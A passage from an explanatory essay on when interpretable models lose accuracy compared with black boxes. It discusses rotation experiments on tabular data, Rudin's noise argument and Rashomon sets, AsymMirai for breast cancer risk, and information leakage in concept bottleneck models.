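Anyone who knows the angle can recover the age as (u − v)/√2, so the feature cost is zero. But a doctor would not recognise u or v. A tree on the original table can test a rule such as "older than 65" with one split. On the rotated table, the rule becomes a slanted boundary, u − v > constant, which a tree can only approximate with a staircase of small steps. In a table with 20 columns, a random rotation makes every new column a mixture of all 20 original ones.

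Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated classification tables whose columns were all numerical, covering subjects such as electricity prices, credit and California houses. Random forests and boosted trees beat every network they tried on the original tables. The order reversed after rotation, with a ResNet (here a plain network with shortcuts between its layers) first, followed by a transformer designed for tables and then the trees.

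*Back to the Roots* (Finke, Hein et al., 2023) repeated the test on simulated particle collisions, in which a model must find a few hundred unusual events among about 120,000. The original table had four columns, such as the mass of a jet of particles. Rotation halved the boosted trees' best score. When the researchers added three columns of random noise before rotating, the trees did no better than chance. A neural network lost a little accuracy in both cases but stayed above chance.

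These experiments are strong evidence that trees depend on having the original columns, but weaker evidence that networks benefit from learning a representation. The ResNet was as accurate on the rotated tables as on the original ones, and it took the lead only because the trees became less accurate.

Grinsztajn and colleagues also did not compare readable models with black boxes, since their random forests and boosted trees are black boxes too. Among readable models, a short decision tree or an EBM would probably lose accuracy when the table is rotated, for the same reason as the ensembles. Ordinary logistic regression would keep its accuracy. If w is the list of weights that suits the original table and R is the rotation, the weights Rw give exactly the same scores on the rotated table, because (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x for every row x. The model would lose its interpretability, however, as it does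 on principal components.

The choice of tables also limits how well the experiment can test Rudin's claim. Grinsztajn and colleagues dropped any table on which default logistic regression came within 5% of both a default ResNet and default boosted trees. They reasoned that a near-tie might mean all the models were already close to the best achievable score. This filter makes sense for comparing trees with networks, but it removes the tables on which a simple model does about as well as a complicated one, so the benchmark can't show how common such tables are.

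Meaningful features are also much easier to recover from a rotated table than from a photograph. A single set of weighted sums undoes the rotation and restores the table's original columns, but detecting wheels from pixels requires nonlinear operations.

### Why irrelevant columns make it worse

Grinsztajn and colleagues explain the result with a theorem from Ng's (2004) *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. A learning method is rotationally invariant if rotating the training data and the test case together never changes its prediction. In symbols, L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx) for every rotation M, where L[S](x) is the prediction for x after training on the dataset S.

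Ng considered a task that should be easy, in which the data has n columns but the label depends only on whether the first exceeds some threshold. He proved that for any rotationally invariant method, there is a task of this kind on which it needs a number of training examples that grows at least in proportion to n. A good feature-selection method needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of n.

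An invariant method treats the original columns no differently from mixtures of them. The label is as likely to depend on 0.6 times column 1 plus 0.8 times column 2, or on any other mixture, as on column 1 alone. With 1,000 columns, the method has to rule out an enormous range of mixtures. A method that favors single columns needs only enough information to pick one of 1,000, which is about ten yes-or-no answers' worth.

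Ng's theorem covers neural networks whose first layer connects every input to every unit, provided that their random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. It also covers logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights by penalising the sum of their squares, because rotation doesn't change that sum. An L1 penalty uses the sum of absolute values, which rotation can change. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours weights that are zero for most columns. In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant column, the L1 version stayed accurate with up to 1,000 columns, while the L2 version's error approached 50%.

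Ng's theorem favours methods that depend on the particular columns they are given. These include many readable models but also some black boxes, so the theorem doesn't separate the two. A single decision tree falls on the same side as a boosted ensemble of thousands, while logistic regression with an L2 penalty falls on the other side with neural networks.

Real tables contain many columns of little use. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed up to half the columns from their tables, starting with the least important, and the accuracy of boosted trees changed little. When they removed the less important half first, rotating the data reduced the trees' accuracy less, which fits the theorem. Adding five columns of noise to Finke and colleagues' unrotated data ruined the neural network's performance, but boosted trees still did better than chance with 50 noise columns.

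The theorem describes a worst case and matters most when there are fewer examples than columns. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues later proved in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) that if the outcome is noisy, invariant methods stay at a disadvantage even with more examples than columns, because they learn the noise as fast as the signal.

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, found the same for yes-or-no outcomes. With n examples and d columns, of which s matter, an invariant method's extra error is at least of the order of (d − 1)/n, while a simple alternative achieves about s log(d)/n. For 1,000 columns of which five matter, the first is roughly 29 times the second, ignoring constant factors. The disadvantage disappears if the training data give each case's true probability,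 but hospital records show only whether a patient had a stroke.

Pixels also have a natural arrangement, but unlike that of a table, it depends on which pixels are neighbours. The small filters of a convolutional network use this arrangement, but a fully connected network doesn't. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) extends Ng's argument to this case, showing that a rotationally invariant method in effect has to learn every rotated version of a task at once. For one constructed task, the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the number of inputs. So convolutional networks succeed on images not only because they can learn features, but also because their designers built in a correct assumption about which inputs belong together.

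### How later tabular networks respond to rotation

Designers of tabular networks have since built in an assumption suited to tables. One method is to process each column separately before combining them, which removes the invariance to rotation. Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest that this is why different versions of the method all improved accuracy. *ExcelFormer* (2023) modifies a transformer to make it less invariant, and tests the changes by rotating the data. On small tables with added noise columns, the modified transformer lost more accuracy under rotation than the unmodified one. The larger loss is the desired result, because it means that the network was relying on the original columns.

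Tabular foundation models can learn a preference for the original columns through training. TabPFN is pretrained on synthetic tables generated from random networks of causes and effects, in which each column is one variable. In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) rotated real tables and found that the tree-based LightGBM lost the most accuracy, a plain neural network lost none, and the first TabPFN lost a little. TabPFN had therefore learned some preference for the original columns, but a much weaker one than trees have.

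TabPFN also shared some of the networks' weakness with irrelevant columns. On its worst dataset, most other methods had an AUROC close to 1 and TabPFN only about 0.98, but it classified every case correctly when given just the five most important columns. It did better in the more recent *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), where its AUROC stayed high as the number of columns rose from 4 to 512, even though only two were informative. That test used synthetic data, which may resemble TabPFN's training tables more than a hospital's records do.

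These changes probably help explain why networks now lead on ordinary, unrotated tables, where trees were ahead in 2022. McCarter also found signs that the second version of TabPFN can approximately learn parity, the task on which curves and pairwise terms fail completely. Neither result makes the networks' predictions easier to follow.

Rotation can even help when a network has computed the columns. Qiao and colleagues compressed image features from DINOv3 into principal components and passed them to four tabular foundation models, including TabPFN-3.5. Rotating the components before passing them to the models raised AUROC by 0.021 to 0.028 with ten labelled images per class. When a task also had ordinary named columns, the researchers left those unchanged.

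The experiment doesn't isolate whether learned features lack a natural orientation, because rotation also changes the effect of rescaling. Principal components differ greatly in how much they vary, and those that vary least are mostly noise when there are few examples. Tabular foundation models rescale every column to the same spread, which gives the noisy components as much weight as the others. Rotation spreads the variation almost evenly over the columns, so the rescaling does less damage. Part of the gain from rotation remained when Qiao and colleagues replaced the column-by-column rescaling with a single overall factor, apparently because these models use relations between columns better than differences in scale. With all the labelled images available, rotation gave no gain for the main model, TabICLv2.

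## Is the cause the features or the noise in the outcome?

Another possible reason interpretable models lose so much more accuracy on photographs than on patient records is a difference in label noise, the randomness in an outcome that remains even when all the inputs are known. You can tell from a photograph whether there is a chair in it, but whether a patient will have a stroke next year depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, so the patient's record can't settle it.

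Tables about people usually have noisy outcomes, while the content of a photograph is nearly certain. Simple models might therefore do well on tables mainly because of the noise, rather than because the columns are meaningful. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to predict strokes from raw brain scans. If simple models do well because of meaningful columns, the hospital should expect to need a neural network. If they do well because of noise, a simple model might do just as well on the scans, because the outcome is as uncertain as it would be in a table.

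### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

In 2001 Leo Breiman described two cultures of statistical modelling. One assumed a simple equation for how the data arose and used it to learn which variables mattered. The other, which he preferred, looked for whatever model predicted best. He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. His random forests predict better by combining many trees, but there are too many for a person to read together.

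In the same paper, Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin argues that this observation undermines Breiman's Occam dilemma, because if many models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are probably simple.

Rudin also thinks Breiman compared only the extremes. Breiman's simple models were linear models and trees from CART, his 1984 program. CART chooses one question at a time and never checks whether the whole tree is the best of its size. Modern programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Even in 2001, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac told Breiman that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman dismissed this as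 an exception.

Newer data from the same company, now called FICO, support Hoadley. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven kinds of model for predicting loan default. An eight-layer neural network had an AUROC of 0.792, logistic regression 0.801 and a two-layer additive model, which the paper counts as interpretable, 0.806. A single tree with seven leaves and the neural network were each right about 72% of the time. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, on the assumption that no accurate interpretable model existed.

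Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems. She accepts that enormously complex networks dominate computer vision and language, which she considers non-noisy. But she says they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and that they can't.

### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, divide the argument into four steps. The first is that noise makes a model's measured error more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases, and someone then flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ. The model's new error is

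e′ = e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = e + ρ(1 − 2e).

If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct prediction as 0, the variance of this loss is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. The variance is highest when e is one half. If e is 5% and each label is flipped with probability ρ = 20%, the error rate rises to 23% and the variance rises from 0.048 to 0.177. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance rises under uniform flips like these and under some less regular kinds of noise, such as flips that are more common in one group of people than another.

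Next, a higher variance makes the training error a less reliable guide to the true error. For N models that are all close to the best, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) ln(N/δ) + √[(2σ²/n) ln(N/δ)],

where n is the number of training cases and σ² is the largest variance among the models. With n = 1,000, N = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the lower variance allows a gap of 3.7 percentage points and the higher one allows 6.6. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the gap actually grows. It did grow when Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets and trained trees of a fixed depth.

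In the third step, an analyst who tests models on held-out data notices the gap and switches to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this analyst with cross-validation, which chose shallower trees as they added noise. For boosted ensembles it chose fewer trees, but an ensemble of 50 trees is no easier to read than one of 200, so the "simpler" models in this argument aren't always interpretable.

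The fourth step concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class whose error is within some margin of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the class. With ten yes-or-no columns, there are 40 possible trees with one question, 12,960 with two full levels of questions and about 849 million with three. Most of the extra trees are bad, so the ratio falls as trees get deeper. Semenova and colleagues prove this under two main assumptions: every leaf of a near-best tree predicts correctly clearly more often than not, and some columns are too weak to make a good tree by themselves. They also measured the ratio for trees on 14 datasets and linear models on six, and it fell as the models became more complex.

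However, a high ratio doesn't mean that a class is accurate, because it compares each model only with the best in its own class. When the task is to tell whether two pixels match, every one-question tree is right half the time, so all of these trees tie for best and the ratio is 100%. Evidence that simple models are accurate has to come from the analyst's tests on held-out data.

Semenova and colleagues also studied the effect of noise when the model class stays fixed. On 12 datasets, flipping up to 25% of the labels increased the average number of near-best trees. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Their only direct proof that noise raises the Rashomon ratio is for ridge regression, a linear model with an L2 penalty, and it covers noise in the inputs, not the outcome.

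The formula for e′ suggests a simpler reason why the set grows. For any two models,

e₁′ − e₂′ = (1 − 2ρ)(e₁ − e₂),

so flipping 20% of the outcomes shrinks a five-point difference to three points. More models then fall within any fixed margin of the best. The same formula limits what noise can do for simple models. On the matching task, the best additive model is right 75% of the time and a four-leaf tree 100%. After 20% of the labels flip, they are right 65% and 80% of the time. Noise narrows the gap but leaves the tree well ahead.

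### Is there a simple model near each good one?

The next step is to show why a large Rashomon set would contain a simple model. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) begins with an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If a share r of the complex models are good, the chance that k random models include at least one good model is about 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. For k = 500, the chance is 99% if one model in 100 is good, but only 0.5% if one in 100,000 is.

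Real simple models are not a random sample, so their main theorem makes other assumptions:

- The simple class is part of the complex class.
- Every near-best complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ.
- A small change in predictions changes the loss only slightly.

If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple, near-best model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr say most of the conditions are hard to verify on real data.

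Rudin's explanation depends mostly on the second assumption, that simple functions can represent complex ones well enough, a condition she states herself. Whether it holds depends on the features. A sum of curves can often stay close to a good complex model when the inputs are age and blood pressure, but no sum of curves over pixels comes close to a network that detects wheels. The explanation therefore depends on the features as well as the noise.

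Dziugaite and colleagues divide a model's error into parts. In their terms, noise mainly adds to the error from learning on a limited sample, which is largest for complex model classes, while the features determine how much worse the best simple model is than the best complex one.

Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption for decision trees by pointing out that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that tree may be far too large to read, so the equivalence doesn't guarantee that a short tree will perform nearly as well. They have better evidence from their work with tabular data, where they often find that a tree about five levels deep performs as well as a boosted ensemble.

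### Separating noise from input type

Interpretable models should lose little accuracy throughout the "noisy" column below if noise is the cause, or throughout the top row if features are the cause.

| | Noisy outcome | Nearly exact outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Named variables** | Heart-attack survey: an EBM is 0.001 AUROC behind a foundation model | Planetary orbits: a short formula is almost exact. Chess: simple models fail on the squares of the pieces |
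| **Raw inputs** | Future breast cancer from mammograms: a partly readable model loses about 0.05 AUROC | Handwritten digits: a linear classifier gets 12% wrong, an early network 0.95% |

Both explanations predict the results for the survey and the digits, so only the other two cells can separate them.

### Breast cancer risk from mammograms

Mirai is a neural network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from a screening mammogram. Its developers trained it on images from 56,786 patients. It passes the four standard images, two of each breast, through a convolutional network and combines the results with a transformer.

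To find out what Mirai's predictions depend on, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, replaced one breast's images with mirror images of the other's. Mirai then predicted a low risk even when there was a visible lesion, which showed that it relies on differences between the left and right breasts. They built a simpler model, AsymMirai, that uses only those differences. It keeps Mirai's convolutional network but replaces the transformer with a direct comparison of the features at matching places in the two breasts. It finds the small window where the features differ most in each of the two types of view, and averages the two differences into a risk score. A radiologist can see both windows on the images.

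They compared the models on the same patients:

| Years ahead | Patients | Mirai AUROC | AsymMirai AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 10,523 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 6,807 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Simplifying the model lowered its accuracy even though the outcome is noisy. Both models scored the same mammograms, and a paired test found a significant difference at every horizon (p = 0.002 or less). Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap, but comparing the intervals does not account for the pairing.

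The accuracy loss also didn't shrink as the outcome became harder to predict. A cancer found within a year may already be in the image, but one that appears after five years may not have existed when the image was taken. If noise in the outcome reduced this loss, AsymMirai should have come closer to Mirai at five years, but the gap was 0.05 at both one and five years. This test is rough because fewer patients had long follow-up, and because AsymMirai gives one score for all horizons while Mirai gives five.

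AsymMirai probably understates how much accuracy a fully readable model would lose, because it uses features from Mirai's network, and nobody can read how that network turns pixels into features. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a later version that uses a newer network's features and is trained partly to match Mirai's five-year predictions, so it depends on black boxes in two ways.

The readable part has practical uses. It let Donnelly and colleagues see when an implant or a badly positioned breast had misled the model. In 183 patients whose window stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next, AsymMirai's three-year AUROC was 0.92. But very few of these patients had cancer, and the paper gives no AUROC for Mirai on the same group.

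Fully readable models of breast cancer risk do exist, but they use named variables, such as age and family history, instead of pixels. Their results against image networks vary:

- Arasu, Habel and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Mammography AI Algorithms with a Clinical Risk Model*, tested five image models, including Mirai, and got AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 for risk over five years. The clinical model scored 0.61, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Ability of Mammography AI Algorithms to Predict Breast Cancer Risk*.
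- In an earlier study by Mirai's developers, which *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes, logistic regression on standard risk factors scored 0.67 and an image network 0.68. Combining the two gave 0.70.
- For high-risk women who had MRI scans, *Breast cancer risk prediction using machine learning* gives 0.558 for logistic regression on risk factors and 0.638 for a network on the scans.

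The gap in these studies therefore ranges from 0.01 to 0.08. Only comparisons on the same patients are worth much, because Mirai's accuracy depends heavily on which patients it is tested on. Its five-year AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.71 when Donnelly and colleagues removed mammograms that doctors had ordered to investigate a suspected problem. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a C-index, a measure similar to AUROC, of 0.63 in Mexican women.

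Mammograms evidently contain information about future cancer that the usual risk factors miss, and networks can extract some of it despite the noise. This is evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. But it comes from only one disease, and we can't tell from a five-year AUROC of 0.71 how much of the remaining error is truly random and how much a better network could remove.

### Chess positions and planetary orbits

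Computers have worked out the exact result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. Simple models still do badly on a table that lists the square of each piece, even though every column has a name. Suppose White has a king and a rook, Black has only a king, and it is Black's move. If the black king stands next to an unprotected rook, Black takes it and the game is a draw. If the white king protects the rook, White normally still wins. Whether the rook is on a good square depends on where both kings are, and a separate curve for the rook's position can't express that.

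Better columns can solve this problem. In the 1980s Alen Shapiro studied endings in which a king and rook face a king and a pawn that is one step from becoming a queen. He described 3,196 positions with 36 columns, most of them yes-or-no facts that a chess expert would check. Standard decision-tree programs classify more than 99% of these positions correctly with a few dozen leaves. The outcome is exact whether the columns hold squares or Shapiro's facts, so noise can't explain the difference. Shapiro's columns already contain much of the chess reasoning, just as the doctors' cell grades contained much of the reasoning for the breast-tumour classifier.

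A rook's square has a clear name but predicts almost nothing on its own, so it isn't a fully meaningful feature. The features could therefore also explain why simple models fail on a table of squares. A fairer test of exact outcomes would use variables that are both named and informative.

Planetary orbits have almost no noise, yet a formula with one variable predicts a planet's year with almost no loss of accuracy. Kepler's third law is T² = a³, where T is the planet's year in Earth years and a is its average distance from the sun in multiples of the Earth's distance. Mars has a = 1.524, so its year is 1.524^1.5 = 1.88 Earth years, which is correct. Simple models can therefore do well without noise if they have the right variables. But physical laws are a biased sample, because physicists spent centuries looking for variables that make the laws short, and the successes became famous.

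Simple models do worse on other tables with nearly exact outcomes. On the wing-noise measurements, for example, the EBM was much less accurate than a neural network. When the outcome is nearly exact, any pattern that a simple model misses is easy to see in its error, whereas in a noisy table the effect of the same omission might be too small to detect.

Semenova and colleagues found fewer near-best trees, and so a smaller Rashomon set, on their cleaner datasets, which include some artificial puzzles called the Monks problems. But only one of those trees needs to be simple. In the first Monks problem, a robot belongs to the target group if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red, and a decision tree can represent this rule exactly. A large Rashomon set is a reason to expect a simple, accurate model, but it is still worth looking for one when the set is small.

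### Have networks made a dent in noisy problems?

Results on some tables support Rudin's statement. On the heart-attack survey and both credit tables in the TabArena benchmark, the best EBM was within about 0.002 AUROC of the neural network it was compared with. A tabular foundation model beat older methods on only two of twelve clinical tasks.

Rudin's statement holds up less well across all of TabArena, where an EBM's error is now roughly 20% higher than the leading foundation model's. Some of that average comes from tables whose outcomes have little noise, such as the one on airline passengers' satisfaction, which her statement doesn't cover. But noise alone doesn't predict which tables will have a large gap. The EBM's gap in AUROC was 0.009 on the airline table, hardly more than the 0.007 on a much less predictable table about which customers leave a bank. On Amazon's access records,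 the gap was 0.022 even though no model came close to perfect.

The word "can't" is also too strong once raw inputs are included. Mirai, a complex network, improved predictions of a noisy outcome, and the AsymMirai paper, which Rudin co-wrote, confirmed its lead. Language is another counterexample, although Rudin lists it among the non-noisy problems. The next word in a text is a noisy outcome because many different words could follow a phrase like "the patient went to the". Networks still predict it far better than older models based on counts of short word sequences, which people can look up in a table.

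The main term in the bound on the gap between true and training error depends on σ²/n, the variance divided by the number of training cases. Language models learn from trillions of words, which may explain why noise doesn't limit them. Noise favours simple models mostly when data are scarce. The heart-attack survey had plenty of data, so the near-tie there is probably due more to the survey's broad answer categories than to noise.

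## Can a network predict named concepts and leave the decision to a simple model?

In the Wisconsin breast-tumour project, a physician graded nine visible properties of the cells, and a simple classifier turned the grades into a diagnosis. A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network for the physician's step. The network predicts named properties, called concepts, from an image, and a second model predicts the outcome from those predictions alone. Ideally, this would combine the accuracy of a deep network with the readability of a scoring system, without anyone having to grade cells by hand.

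Researchers built systems of this kind for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a method that works for almost any network. The method resizes one of the network's layers to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to predict its concept.

### Three ways to train it

Let x be the image, c the concepts as people labelled them, and y the outcome. The model has a concept predictor g and a head f, and its prediction is f(g(x)). The training images need labels for both c and y, but new images need neither. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

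- **Independent:** g learns to predict c from the image, and f separately learns to predict y from the true concepts. The two parts first meet when the model is used.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns to predict y from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_c(g(x), c), added up over the training images. L_y is the error on the outcome and L_c the error on the concepts.

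The number λ sets the weight of the concept error in joint training. With λ close to zero, the joint version becomes an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it becomes the sequential version. In joint training, the error on the outcome also changes g, so a unit labelled "red wing" can start responding to anything that helps identify the species. The head of an independent model learns only from true concepts, so it can't learn to rely on such changes.

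### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the models on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colours and beak shapes. They also tested them on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the models had to predict a radiologist's grade of arthritis, from 0 to 3, by way of ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

| Model | Knees: root-mean-square error | Birds: wrong species |
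|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee data, the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the bird data, the joint model loses 2.4 percentage points and the independent model loses 6.5, making 37% more errors than the ordinary network. The network in the last row is a slightly fairer comparison, because it was trained on the same concept labels but did not have to base its answer on them. Compared with that network, the joint model loses 3.7 points and the independent model loses 7.8.

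Only the bird models have a readable head, a single layer of weights. The head of the knee models was a small neural network with three layers. Koh and colleagues also tried a linear head for the knees and got similar accuracy, so using a simpler model on the ten concepts lost little accuracy.

### Correcting a concept

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can overwrite that prediction and let the head recompute the grade. An ordinary network has no unit she could change this way. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

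The simulated radiologist never makes a mistake, and real radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so a true label reveals part of the answer. A real user would probably gain less. The bird labels are even more artificial, because Koh and colleagues set them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings.

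The benefit of correcting concepts also depended on how the model was trained. Independent models did best once all the concepts were correct, since their heads had learned from true concepts. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse on the knee data when it received the true concepts, evidently because its head had learned to use the concept units for something other than the concepts.

### What an incomplete list costs

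The split into model cost and feature cost also applies here, with the true concepts C as the features φ(X). When the concept list omits the property that separates two species, the lost accuracy is a feature cost, and a more complicated head can't recover it.

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on small pictures of clothing. The eight concepts sort the ten equally common types of clothing into only six groups. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, for example, are all "tops". With only the true concepts, a classifier can do no better than name one type per group, which is right 60% of the time. A linear classifier on the true concepts reached 60.0%, so the model cost is zero. An ordinary network reached 92.7% from the pixels, so the feature cost is at least 32.7 points.

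The bird list is complete because each species has its own profile of 112 concepts. Given the true concepts, Kalampalikis and colleagues' linear classifier identified every bird correctly. Koh and colleagues' independent model got 24% wrong because it had to predict the concepts first. Its average error per concept was 3.4%, or nearly four mistakes per photograph across the 112 concepts. If φ(X) stands for the predicted concepts instead of the true ones, these mistakes count towards the feature cost too.

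*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independent model limited to these concepts got 47.6% of the species right, and a model that also had 500 unnamed units got 73.3%. Both had linear heads, so nearly all of the difference comes from what the 22 concepts leave out.

Most real lists of concepts are incomplete. Someone has to think of the relevant properties in advance and then label them in thousands of images, although language models can now write the lists.

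### Two species that share every concept

Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained an ordinary concept bottleneck model on the clothing. It got 91.2% right, though the concepts allow only 60%.

Suppose, for example, that two species of bird are equally common and share every concept on the list, including red wings. A model given only the true concepts would have to guess the species, and would be right 50% of the time. But the network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. Suppose its score for "red wing" is 0.6 for every bird of species A and 0.9 for every bird of species B. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept predictions are perfect. A head that answers "B" whenever the score exceeds 0.75 is then right 100% of the time.

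The extra information in the score is called leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure it as the accuracy above the best possible from the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0).

In the example, Λ is 100 − 50 = 50 points. For the clothing model it is 91.2 − 60.0 = 31.2 points. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it in bits instead, as the information that the scores ĉ add about the outcome once the true concepts are known:

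I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the species and the scores remove it, so the leakage is one bit. Both measures are always zero when the true concepts determine the outcome, as they do on the full bird list. A model could still use its beak score to infer the wing colour on that list, and neither measure would detect it.

Leakage makes the readable head misleading. In the example, the head has a positive weight on "red wing" for species B, so a reader would conclude that red wings are evidence for B, although both species have them. Correcting the scores also makes the predictions worse. If a user changes the "red wing" score of a species A bird from 0.6 to the true value of 1, the head switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Correcting every bird lowers the accuracy to 50%. Corrections also lowered the clothing model's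 accuracy, to the 60% that the true concepts allow.

Joint training can actively favour a leak. If the network scores both species at 1, the concept loss is zero and the head has to guess, which gives a log loss of ln 2 = 0.69. With scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the average concept loss is (0.51 + 0.11)/2 = 0.31. A head that computes σ(20(s − 0.75)) from the score s gives the right species a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05. The leaky solution therefore has the lower total whenever

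0.05 + 0.31λ < 0.69,

or λ below about 2.1. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds.

A larger λ doesn't necessarily stop the leak. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 separate the species just as well if the head is steep enough, and that solution gives the lowest total loss for any λ up to about 43. The scores then look almost perfect, so the leak is harder to notice.

### Leakage that nobody trained for

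Concept predictions can carry information that the true concepts don't, even in sequential training, where the concept predictor never receives the outcome. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and tried to predict whether each remaining digit was odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was "no" for every image, so the expected accuracy was 50%, but the sequential model reached 69%.

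The scores depend on how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 usually looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so even a very low score contains some information about the digit's shape. In this set, a single summary of the pixels (the first principal component) separated odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy, and the score for "is a 4" followed that summary closely.

Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the concepts with meaningless ones, each a random flat cut through the space of possible images. A network could tell odd digits from even ones 92% of the time from the scores on 100 of these concepts, compared with 99% from the pixels. Rounding each score to yes or no lowered the 92% to 78%, still far above chance. So high accuracy is poor evidence that a list contains the right concepts, especially if the list is long.

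Joint training leaks more. In another test, the outcome was the majority vote of three independent yes-or-no concepts, but the list named only two. Those two determine the outcome if they match, but they differ half the time, and the outcome then depends on the third. The best possible accuracy from the two is therefore ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%, and the best possible AUROC is 0.875. The jointly trained model reached an AUROC of 0.999.

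Adding a third, unnamed unit for the missing concept did not fix this. The new unit did not reliably learn that concept, and the two named units still carried information about it. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, a method that Rudin helped develop, which makes the units for different concepts uncorrelated. Information leaked there too, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

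Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, repeated the knee experiment with only one concept at a time. These are the root-mean-square errors:

| Input to the head | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent model's predictions | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential model's predictions | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
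| Joint model's predictions | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model did nearly as well with a single concept as with all ten, so that one unit, whatever its label, must have carried something like an overall estimate of how bad the knee was. The independent model's errors stayed close to those obtained with the true labels. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only version that works as intended.

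### Closing the leak

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the head. In the two-species example, both scores become 1 and the accuracy falls to 50%. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data in which the concepts were irrelevant to the outcome. Accuracy was high with scores and fell to about 50% with rounding, as it should have. On the clothing data, two models with yes-or-no concepts got 52% and 58%, both below the 60% limit.

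Rounding compensates for a fault that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes to the models' design. The training objective rewards each unit for encoding its concept but does not penalise it for encoding more. A unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. On pictures of simple coloured objects, the units of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, even though orientation was not one of the listed concepts and was irrelevant to the task.

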